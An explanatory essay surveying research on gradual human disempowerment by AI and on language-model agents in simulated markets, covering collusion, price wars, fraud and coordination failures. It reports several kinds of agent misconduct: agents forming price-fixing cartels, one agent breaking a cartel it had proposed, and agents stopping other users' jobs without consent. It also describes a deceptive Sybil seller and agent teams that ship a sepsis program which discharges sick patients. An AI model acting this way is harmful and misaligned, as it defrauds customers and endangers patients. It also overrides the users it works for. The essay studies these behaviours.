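In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions have served people reasonably well until now partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But economies, states and cultures also need people to function, so they have had to keep people fairly healthy, skilled and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove it.

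People influence the economy largely through the wages they earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money, and they can pay for it because somebody needs their work too. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their main income and much of their say in what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both. The change may begin before AI can do a job. Students who expect AI to take over translation have less reason to learn it, so fewer people can translate and firms need AI more.

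Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, a historian of European states, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Even autocrats wanted educated workers, and investment in schooling helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later. By contrast, "rentier states", which live on revenue such as oil money, can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and need everyone else less. AI could put many more governments in that position. It could also replace human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

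Until now, cultures have needed people to hold ideas and pass them on. This has limited how harmful an ideology can become, because one that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write and share most of a culture, and eventually become much of its audience, that limit weakens. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those conversations and articles became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make models from other companies behave like Sydney.

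Competition could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In the relative case, the market works well and people may be richer than ever, but they decide very little. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence each other for good or ill, so a healthy one won't necessarily rescue a failing one. Voters could tell the government to protect jobs, but companies can also influence voters and the government. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation, and they can do so more effectively as they become richer.

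Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and a government taxes AI companies to give everyone a comfortable income. People now depend on the government for their income, but it no longer needs the revenue from their work. If it later restricts elections, they can't put pressure on it by going on strike. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content also gains more control over what they read.

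None of this requires AI systems to collude. Cowen (2025), in *Gradual Empowerment?*, responded that AIs in China and America were unlikely to collude much, and he expected "checks and balances forever". Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, answered that the argument doesn't depend on collusion, and that checks and balances between humans do not keep monkeys alive. A balance of power mainly protects those who already have some power, and rivals who hold each other in check may still both take from those who have none.

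### Which steps have evidence behind them

The most direct measurements so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users sent AI-written messages and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

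Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. This suggests that a company that trains its AI on user ratings could weaken its customers' judgement by giving them what they like. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. The study does not measure whether companies or governments need people less than before.

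The steps in the wider argument have very different amounts of support:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hand work and some decisions to AI agents | Observed | Business surveys, one of which also found firms becoming more cautious |
| Some people let AI make personal decisions for them | Observed, but rarely severe | Sharma and colleagues |
| Governments that need citizens less become less responsive | Observed in some rentier states | Kulveit and colleagues |
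| AI replaces people in nearly all work | Extrapolated | AI's growing abilities and low copying costs |
| Automated firms form a self-sufficient economy | Extrapolated | Agents that already buy and negotiate |
| Automated security forces make revolt hopeless | Extrapolated | Existing surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Owners, voters and courts fail to act in time | Assumed | Comfort, confusion and dependence |
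| Losses reinforce one another faster than resistance grows | Assumed | Historical cases, some of which point the other way |
| The loss is permanent | Assumed | Automated states and lost human skills |

### Why would nobody act?

Owners have an obvious reason to intervene, since the companies belong to them. Alexander thought people should remain the stockholders of last resort, so an economy that served nobody could arise only by accident. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly expects power to concentrate among some people rather than be lost by everyone. Mowshowitz thinks the argument that people will lose control needs a further assumption that they will increasingly set AIs up to act outside any owner's control because those AIs do better. But an owner can let an AI act without interference and still keep the right to replace it. Investors who never interfere with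 a fund manager can move their money elsewhere, and keeping this option costs them little. Competition could easily take away owners' day-to-day control, but it is harder to see why it would take away their ownership.

Voters might do nothing because they are comfortable. In the fast version of the Production Web, automated organisations build 10,000 free houses a day, and homeowners receive cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Firms under fierce competition would pay for these gifts only while people could still cause them trouble, so the gifts are a sign that voters still have some power. But voters may not use that power until the gifts stop, and by then they may have lost it.

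However, a slow transition would create people who lose out early. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes in creative industries over AI. The workers AI displaces are now often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

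The Luddites did not stop the power loom, though, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting direct impact. He also imagines a powerful bloc whose jobs depend on AI defending it against the protesters. People seem very likely to resist, but it is much less clear that they will win.

A lot depends on which jobs are automated first. If office workers lose their jobs while the state still needs human soldiers and officials, they can vote, protest and find allies among those soldiers and officials. If the government automates the police and army first, protests may achieve little. It also matters what institutions a country has before its government comes to need its citizens less. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

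The Production Web scenario seems least convincing where it explains why courts fail to stop the companies. Cheap goods may defeat a competition lawsuit, but a company that poisons a town's water can break other laws whatever it charges. Judges might miss the gradual loss of control, which has no obvious victim, but still recognise the environmental damage that kills people at the end. Critch gives a better reason for the failure in the version where banks adapt. Governments in that version can't shut the companies down without a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. A judge could rule against a company, but nobody would be able to enforce the decision.

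### Could the same feedback protect people?

If links between institutions can carry influence in any direction, they should also be able to strengthen human control. The tobacco example supports this. Governments eventually taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising, smoking became less acceptable, and further restrictions became easier to pass. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that makes the risk worse but not feedback that would slow it down.

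Even harmful feedback doesn't have to end in total loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and that each loss causes another one half as large somewhere else. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20 points and goes no higher. If *L* is the initial loss and each round is *k* times the size of the one before, the total is

*L* / (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

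With *k* at 0.9, a 10-point loss would grow to 100. At 1 or above, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Gains would grow in the same way, so with *k* at 0.5, a law that gave people 10 points of influence could eventually be worth 20. Nobody has measured *k* or agreed on a scale for measuring influence. So even if losses reinforce each other, we don't know how far they would go, or whether they would outweigh gains.

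Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect mostly losses. Companies save money when they replace staff with AI, governments that automate gain an advantage over other governments, and lonely people may enjoy an AI companion with endless patience. These incentives push the economy, the state and culture in the same direction, even without feedback between them. The argument therefore depends mainly on how strong the incentives are, especially how much it costs a company or government to keep people in control. Feedback would determine how quickly the losses spread.

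*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently losing any realistic way to restore it, so heavy dependence on AI does not qualify by itself. But early choices can become very hard to reverse, as Jedlička illustrates with the British law of 1846 that settled a dispute over railway gauges. A law that gave human directors the power to halt an automated company might last in the same way, especially if companies built their systems around it. Adding that power to companies that had run without it for years would be much harder.

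## What happens when AI agents are put in a market together?

Researchers can test small parts of the argument about competition by letting AI agents run simulated firms. In most of these experiments, a language model reads a description of the market, sets a price, and sees the results before setting the next one. In some of these markets, sellers undercut each other until most go bankrupt and the market collapses. In others, sellers keep prices well above the competitive level without agreeing to.

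### Five firms and fifty customers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market called The Crash, in which five firms sell an identical product to 50 consumers for 365 days. Each firm starts with $500 and decides every day how much stock to buy and what price to charge. It pays $1 per unit, $2 a day in overheads, and a daily tax of 5% of its cash. About 30 consumers arrive on an average day, and each consumer compares a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

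The outcome depended heavily on which model ran the firms. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Every firm run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived. The Gemini and GPT firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, but by the end the average price had risen to 3.4 times the unit cost in the Gemini markets and 3.7 times in the GPT markets. The Sonnet firms settled at 1.9 times the unit cost, and their prices hardly moved.

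Karten and colleagues ran each version only three times, so the percentages for each model are based on just 15 firms. Thirteen Gemini firms and 10 GPT firms failed. Firms in the same run also tend to fail together, so the evidence is weaker than 15 independent observations would be. Even if Sonnet markets crashed one time in three, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing no crashes in three runs.

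### Why more comparison led to more bankruptcies

Shoppers usually gain from comparing more prices, but in The Crash more comparison led to more bankruptcies. Karten and colleagues suggest that firms compete more aggressively when they see more of each other's prices. The way customers choose may be enough to explain it, though. Suppose that all five firms charge different prices and have plenty of stock. They would then divide the customers like this:

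| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A customer who looks at only one firm buys from it at any price, so the firm gains nothing by cutting its price. When customers look at all five firms, one that charges a cent more than the cheapest loses all its customers. That firm still pays its overheads and the tax, so its $500 would run out after about 51 days even if it bought no stock.

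Karten and colleagues also tested "stabilizing firms", which were instructed to price above cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. With one visible price, three stabilizing firms out of five were enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or below for every model. With five visible prices, more than 65% of firms failed for every model, including Sonnet, even when all five were stabilizing firms. Since they were told not to sell at a loss, many presumably failed for lack of customers.

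Economists would expect human firms to struggle here too. When products are identical and customers see every price, competition in theory pushes the price down to the cost of making one more unit, which leaves nothing to pay the overheads. Karten and colleagues had no human control group, so their results don't show that AI managers cope worse than people would. The differences between models are more informative, because the Sonnet firms survived in conditions that ruined most of the others.

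The result is still a warning for people who expect AI shopping agents to improve markets. An agent that compares every phone contract, as Shahidi and colleagues imagine, moves its user from the top row of the table to the bottom one. Real sellers have some protection because their products differ, and few lose every customer over a one-cent price difference. Sellers of near-identical goods with high overheads have less protection.

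### One seller with many names

Karten and colleagues' other market, The Lemon Market, tests whether buyers can cope with fraud. Twelve sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. A single AI secretly runs several of the sellers, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, and advertises poor cars as good ones. It writes its listings in different styles so that they seem unrelated. When bad reviews push one identity's reputation below 0.3 out of 1, the AI replaces that identity with a new one that starts at 0.8.

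With three false identities, the fraudster took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it ran three-quarters of the sellers but took only 10% to 17%. Buyers protected themselves partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten a round to six. Some of this drop was probably unavoidable, since only three honest sellers remained. Buyers could still have avoided more of the bad cars by relying on reputation more consistently, because honest sellers' reputations were near perfect while those of the false identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. When the fraudster ran six identities, instructing buyers to check each listing's price and reputation against its description cut the fraudster's share by about 30%.

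### What training changed

Karten and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on the outcomes of simulated markets. In The Crash, the trained firms' survival rate rose from 21% to 87%. The survival rate of ordinary firms competing with them also rose, from zero at the start of training to 68% by the end, because the trained firms no longer joined the race to the bottom. Training made less difference in The Lemon Market, where the share of false sellers the model detected rose from 88% to 92%.

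Customers paid for some of this stability through higher prices, which settled near $2 in the trained markets, twice the unit cost. A firm that serves six of the 30 daily customers needs to charge only about $1.33 to cover its stock and overheads, and the tax takes only a small share of its cash.

Karten and colleagues rank models by an Economic Alignment Score, which averages stability, resistance to fraud, the share of the market that survives, and profit. Their trained model came first out of 20 with 0.79, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 with 0.60 and GPT 5.4 with 0.38. But the score doesn't penalise high prices, so a cartel of honest firms with steady prices would also score very well. A firm that refuses to cut its price can save a market from collapse, but it can also help sellers overcharge.

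### How sellers can overcharge without agreeing to

In tacit collusion, sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Economists measure it against the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the firms would charge.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives figures for a market with four firms and a unit cost of 1. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each firm earns 0.08 a round at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. If one firm undercuts the others by charging 1.50, it earns 0.34 that round. But if the others respond by returning to the competitive price, it earns 0.08 in every later round instead of 0.20. Let *δ* be how much a firm values a unit of profit next round compared with one now. If the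 punishment lasts forever, this undercut doesn't pay as long as

*δ* ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

So a fairly patient firm will leave the high price alone if it expects the others to retaliate. Nobody has to send a message.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that pricing software can learn to collude by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and increasingly picks the best. They could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. Their prices typically ended up somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices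 again. The result also held with unequal costs, more sellers and uncertain demand.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared self-learning programs with human sellers in the same market and found that the programs could make the market more collusive. In three-firm markets, the programs weakened competition if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

Some economists doubt that the programs really coordinate. Lee cites studies in which high prices arose because the programs had not explored enough, so they may have stopped before discovering that undercutting is profitable. Q-learning is also unattractive to real firms because training it is slow and costly and competitors can easily exploit it.

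### Language models do it without training

Language models avoid much of this problem because they can set a reasonable price in a market they have never seen. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of rival firms for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices and its own results, and left itself notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the other firm.

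Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level in both. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profit, and firms using it earned close to monopoly profits. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were lower than with the first. Agents given the first version also confirmed this fact when asked, so a reminder alone may have changed how agents used it.

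The agents' notes contained a possible reason for the high prices. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again, and it charged substantially more. Fear of price wars, or at least text expressing it, therefore raises prices, though the rarity of these sentences suggests that other causes matter too.

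Keystone, a consultancy, found no sustained collusion when it ran a small version of the experiment with GPT-4o and o3-mini. It named newer models and longer runs as the main differences from the original. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because when Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits rose 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

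Language models can also collude by means other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) let two firms choose how much of two products to make. The firms divided the market, each withdrawing from the product the other could make more cheaply.

### What breaks the collusion

Real firms differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-4 do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test which differences matter:

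| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this agrees with the standard theory, in which sellers find it harder to collude when they are impatient, poorly informed or numerous. Pairing models of different sizes had little effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. However, the effect of patience may depend on how firmly the instructions are worded. When Fish and colleagues told their agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices hardly changed.

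Five sellers were enough for nearly competitive prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. The Crash also had five sellers, but most of its Gemini and GPT firms went bankrupt. Keppo and colleagues' sellers have no overheads and can't go out of business, so undercutting looks like healthy competition. When firms have bills to pay and leave permanently if they run out of cash, undercutting can end in monopoly.

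Lee's October 2026 study is a larger test of mixed markets. In each run, four firms competed for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each of 11 combinations of models. The models were the cheapest ones from four companies, with their reasoning turned down as far as possible. On a scale where 0% is competitive profit and 100% is monopoly profit, all-Claude markets reached 79%, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets fell below 0% because prices usually drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

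Mixing models only sometimes made markets more competitive. Markets with one firm run by each company's model averaged 2%, close to competition, but markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms reached 92%, higher than markets with only Gemini or only Claude. Gemini always opened at a price of 3.00, well above the monopoly level, and the firms that lowered their prices to just below Gemini's earned more than it did.

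Much of this looks more like inertia than disciplined collusion. After round 30, when a competitor undercut a Gemini or Claude firm, the firm cut its own price in the next round only about one time in five. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices never moved from the opening 3.00, and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A single competitor that keeps undercutting could take many customers from agents that overcharge out of inertia, but if agents overcharge because they expect punishment for undercutting, that competitor has a reason not to undercut either.

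### Cartels by email

Sellers in these pricing experiments cannot talk to each other, but they can in Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version, in which an AI runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and handles stock, prices, suppliers and disruptions. It starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, they can email, trade with and pay each other, and they know that their competitors are AIs but not which ones.

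In a round in July 2026, the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (The $11,182 that Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives for Opus 5 is its average in the test without rivals.)

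The betrayal supports Cowen's view that collusion tends to be unstable. But customers benefited little at first, because the $2.14 price was still 43% above what the sellers paid.

Other Claude models have formed cartels. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a successor that formed fewer cartels but also performed worse in the test. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

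These models had a very narrow goal, which was to make more money than the other models, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A real company would probably also tell its agents to obey the law, so the Arena is better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they would do it. Still, it shows that they can propose a cartel, explain its benefits and exploit its members without human help.

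### Would agents trade if nobody set up a market?

All of these markets were built in advance, and each agent was told to run a business. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether economic relations would arise with less setup. They put six identical agents in a world where each needed energy to stay active. The agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but had no instructions about whether to trade, share or compete.

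In one trial world with no work to do, the agents talked and chose leaders but never gave each other energy. Zhang and Shang then ran 24 worlds for 25 days each, half with GPT agents and half with DeepSeek agents, and offered three cybersecurity puzzles a day to solve for a reward. In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers, including gifts and loans, although two worlds had none. Of these transfers, 34 went to agents without enough energy for the next day's charge, and in 30 of those cases the agent survived that day.

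Politics mattered as well as trade. In half of the main worlds, the election winner decided who could work on which puzzle, while in the others the system assigned puzzles at random. Winners who controlled the assignments gave themselves more of the work, and inequality was higher in their worlds. But there were also fewer working days when no one was assigned a puzzle, and the longest stretch an agent went without work was shorter. Some winners also traded access to work for votes.

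In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. They still competed for office, and they promised access to work 36 times and kept nine of those promises.

So some exchange can arise without a script, but it depends on scarcity and on what agents have the power to give. These economies were also very poor. Agents in the main worlds solved 62 of as many as 900 available puzzles, and the average agent lasted about 11 of the 25 days. Zhang and Shang recorded mainly gifts, loans and political favours, which are quite different from exchange in Hayek's tin market, where strangers learn from prices what to save.

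### How far the results carry over

The Crash leaves out several things that might rescue a real market. No new firm can enter, whereas somebody would normally open a rival if the last surviving firm charged more than three times its costs. The average number of arriving customers stays the same whatever the firms charge. There are also no lenders to keep a sound business going through a price war. But Karten and colleagues think real complications, such as sudden shifts in demand that hit everyone at once, would probably make collapse worse.

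The collusion studies also leave out new sellers, which matters because high profits attract competitors. But some real markets have only a few sellers. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations that found margins rose in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory, although it concerns older software, not language models.

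*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, covers more of a market's activity than a pricing game does. Consumers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay, while other agents act for the businesses. Researchers can measure how much consumers gain and how easily their agents can be manipulated. This makes the simulation a better test of whether a market serves its customers than a score based on surviving firms and their profits. Its consumers and businesses are invented, though.

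Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that nobody has yet built a full society of AI agents. They think one would need four properties: agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and a large population whose members keep interacting. Economic experiments give agents competing objectives but are usually small and tightly constrained, often with two agents interacting in a fixed way. One social simulation reached 10,000 agents, but they shared cooperative goals. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large and open-ended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a post comes from an agent's own decision or its user's prompt.

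Small experiments can't reveal effects that appear only in large populations, and those effects might be good or bad. Thousands of sellers would find it harder to collude than four would, but a failure can also spread to more participants in a large market.

Developers also replace models faster than researchers can test them. Later models might handle The Crash easily, but the ranking gives little reason to assume so, because larger models didn't reliably do better. Mistral 7B scored 0.57, while Gemma 3 27B, almost four times its size, scored 0.35. The finding that behaviour varies widely between models, and even with the wording of the instructions, seems more likely to last.

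For the market sense of "benign", the experiments give little support to the idea that AI agents produce good order by default. Similar agents went bankrupt, competed normally or overcharged, depending on the conditions. But a marketplace or regulator can influence some of those conditions, such as the number of sellers and the data they share.

### Why they reveal little about human control

Humans could not lose control in any of these experiments, because the researchers write the rules and can stop the simulation whenever they like. The customers in The Crash are a few lines of code, so they have no jobs to lose and no government to influence.

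The studies offer only a small observation about whether merchants understand what their pricing software does. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it said no. Yet GPT-4 agents had done something very similar in their experiment. A merchant who believed this answer would still have the right to set prices but might not know how the software was using that right.

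A more direct test would put people inside the market. Researchers could require a person to approve every price for some sellers, let competing sellers set prices without approval, and measure how much profit the approval costs. They could also record how soon people start to approve every price without reading it. This would give a first estimate of the cost of keeping people in control, and much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on that cost.

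## Does the danger disappear if every AI serves its own user faithfully?

Much AI safety research aims at one-to-one alignment, meaning that an AI reliably tries to do what its own user wants. Even if this research fully succeeded, and no agent lied to its user or pursued goals of its own, the agents' combined actions could still leave their users worse off.

Suppose ten neighbours each have a faithful agent. Each agent can take an action, such as ordering a van delivery at night, that benefits its own user by 3 but harms each of the ten neighbours, including its user, by 1. Acting leaves the user 2 better off whatever the other nine agents do, so a faithful agent acts. But when all ten act, each user gains 3 and loses 10, a net loss of 7.

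| Users who hold back | Result for each of them | Result for each user who acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −7 |
| One | −9 | −6 |
| Four | −6 | −3 |
| All ten | 0 | – |

A single agent working for all ten users would refuse every delivery, because each one brings 3 and does 10 in harm. Separate agents could also get everyone to 0 by agreeing not to act, but the agreement has to be binding, since any user gains 2 by breaking it. It doesn't have to include everyone, because four users who hold back together end up at −6, which is better than the −7 they get when everyone acts. The six who stay out do better still, so each user would prefer the others to sign.

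The same trap exists whenever an action is worth more to a user than that user's share of the harm, but less than the total harm. A shared agent avoids it, but has to weigh its users' interests against each other. If one neighbour valued a delivery at 12, an agent that added up gains and losses would order it and leave the other nine with the noise.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied 77 scenarios in which users had different goals but needed the same scarce resource. They compared a single coordinator that served everybody with separate agents that each served one user and could message each other. In one scenario, four researchers shared an overnight budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure usage, but wanted to run jobs that needed 288 million.

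With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, separate agents did worse in each of these settings:

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight token budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for bug fixes before a software release | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, each patient's facts in one call | 83% | 71% |
| Full clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

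The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic rows show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient whose slot was taken got a new one. In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

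Often the agents failed by doing too little, and few of these failures looked like the neighbours' problem, in which loyal agents do too much. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever touched the token budget fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In 80% of the clinic cases where Opus 5 missed a patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message often arrived after the order was placed.

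The closest match to the neighbours was in the token budget scenario, where agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so it may have helped the group while angering the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk. The study is therefore good evidence that separate agents coordinate badly, but weaker evidence that they do so because they are loyal to different users.

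Paliskara and colleagues also found simple fixes. Adding a lead agent improved results at every group size in the token-budget test. In the clinic test, three extra instructions, including one to book urgent patients the same day, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. A coordinator without those instructions reached 84.3%. For group orders, the best single fix was software that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages.

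Each of these fixes needed somebody with authority over the whole workspace, such as a clinic that can write booking rules for the agents that use its calendar. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared settings that arise on their own may have no lead and no common instructions. The accidental, permeable economy that Tomašev and colleagues expect by default would be a setting of this kind.

### Teams with a single employer

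In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had no conflicting users. One agent acted as project manager and divided a programming job among eight others running on the same model. In the first task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

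No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those patients and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to lower costs, and teams accepted more than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

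On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade popularity against accuracy, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company can't assume that a team of copies will behave like the single copy it tested, and a team's good behaviour on one task doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help because each assumes somebody else will. Each coding agent finished its own part, but the teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it would send sick patients home, and to fix this if they did. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers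 accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the gap for the recommender.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A group chat helped some models but not others, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety.

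That last result is some evidence against Drexler's idea that services can check one another. But he wanted reviewers with different histories and opposed roles, and the AIs in the study were copies of one model working on the same project. The study also covered only Claude models.

It is debatable whether the agents in these teams were faithful. Each did the job its manager gave it, and an agent that rewrites a colleague's work without permission can cause harm too. But no one in the teams was responsible for the overall result. A company can give someone that responsibility within its own team, but in a market it would have to come from the law or an agreement between companies.

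### Would honest advisers raise the alarm?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, doubted in 2021 comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* that Critch's Production Web could form if AI systems served their users faithfully. Christiano accepted that a faithful firm would automate and trade as hard as any other, but argued that it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who would want food and oxygen. If these ran short, faithful AIs should work as hard to secure them as others work to build factories. He also asked why an AI chief executive that saw disaster coming wouldn't explain it to the board.

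Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI to stop checking in so often. In Critch's scenario, the AI and the board meet regularly at first, which helps the AI understand what the board wants. Then competitors drop the meetings and move faster. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

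Christiano thought this AI was plainly misaligned. He considers two kinds of AI central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent: one that keeps its owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really want, and one that won't return its owners' property when they ask.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Christiano treated alignment as a yes-or-no question, while Critch treated it as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1. For example, if an AI respects its owner's wishes in 99.99% of decisions and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of making no errors in 10,000 decisions. How much these errors matter depends on whether the owner can correct them.

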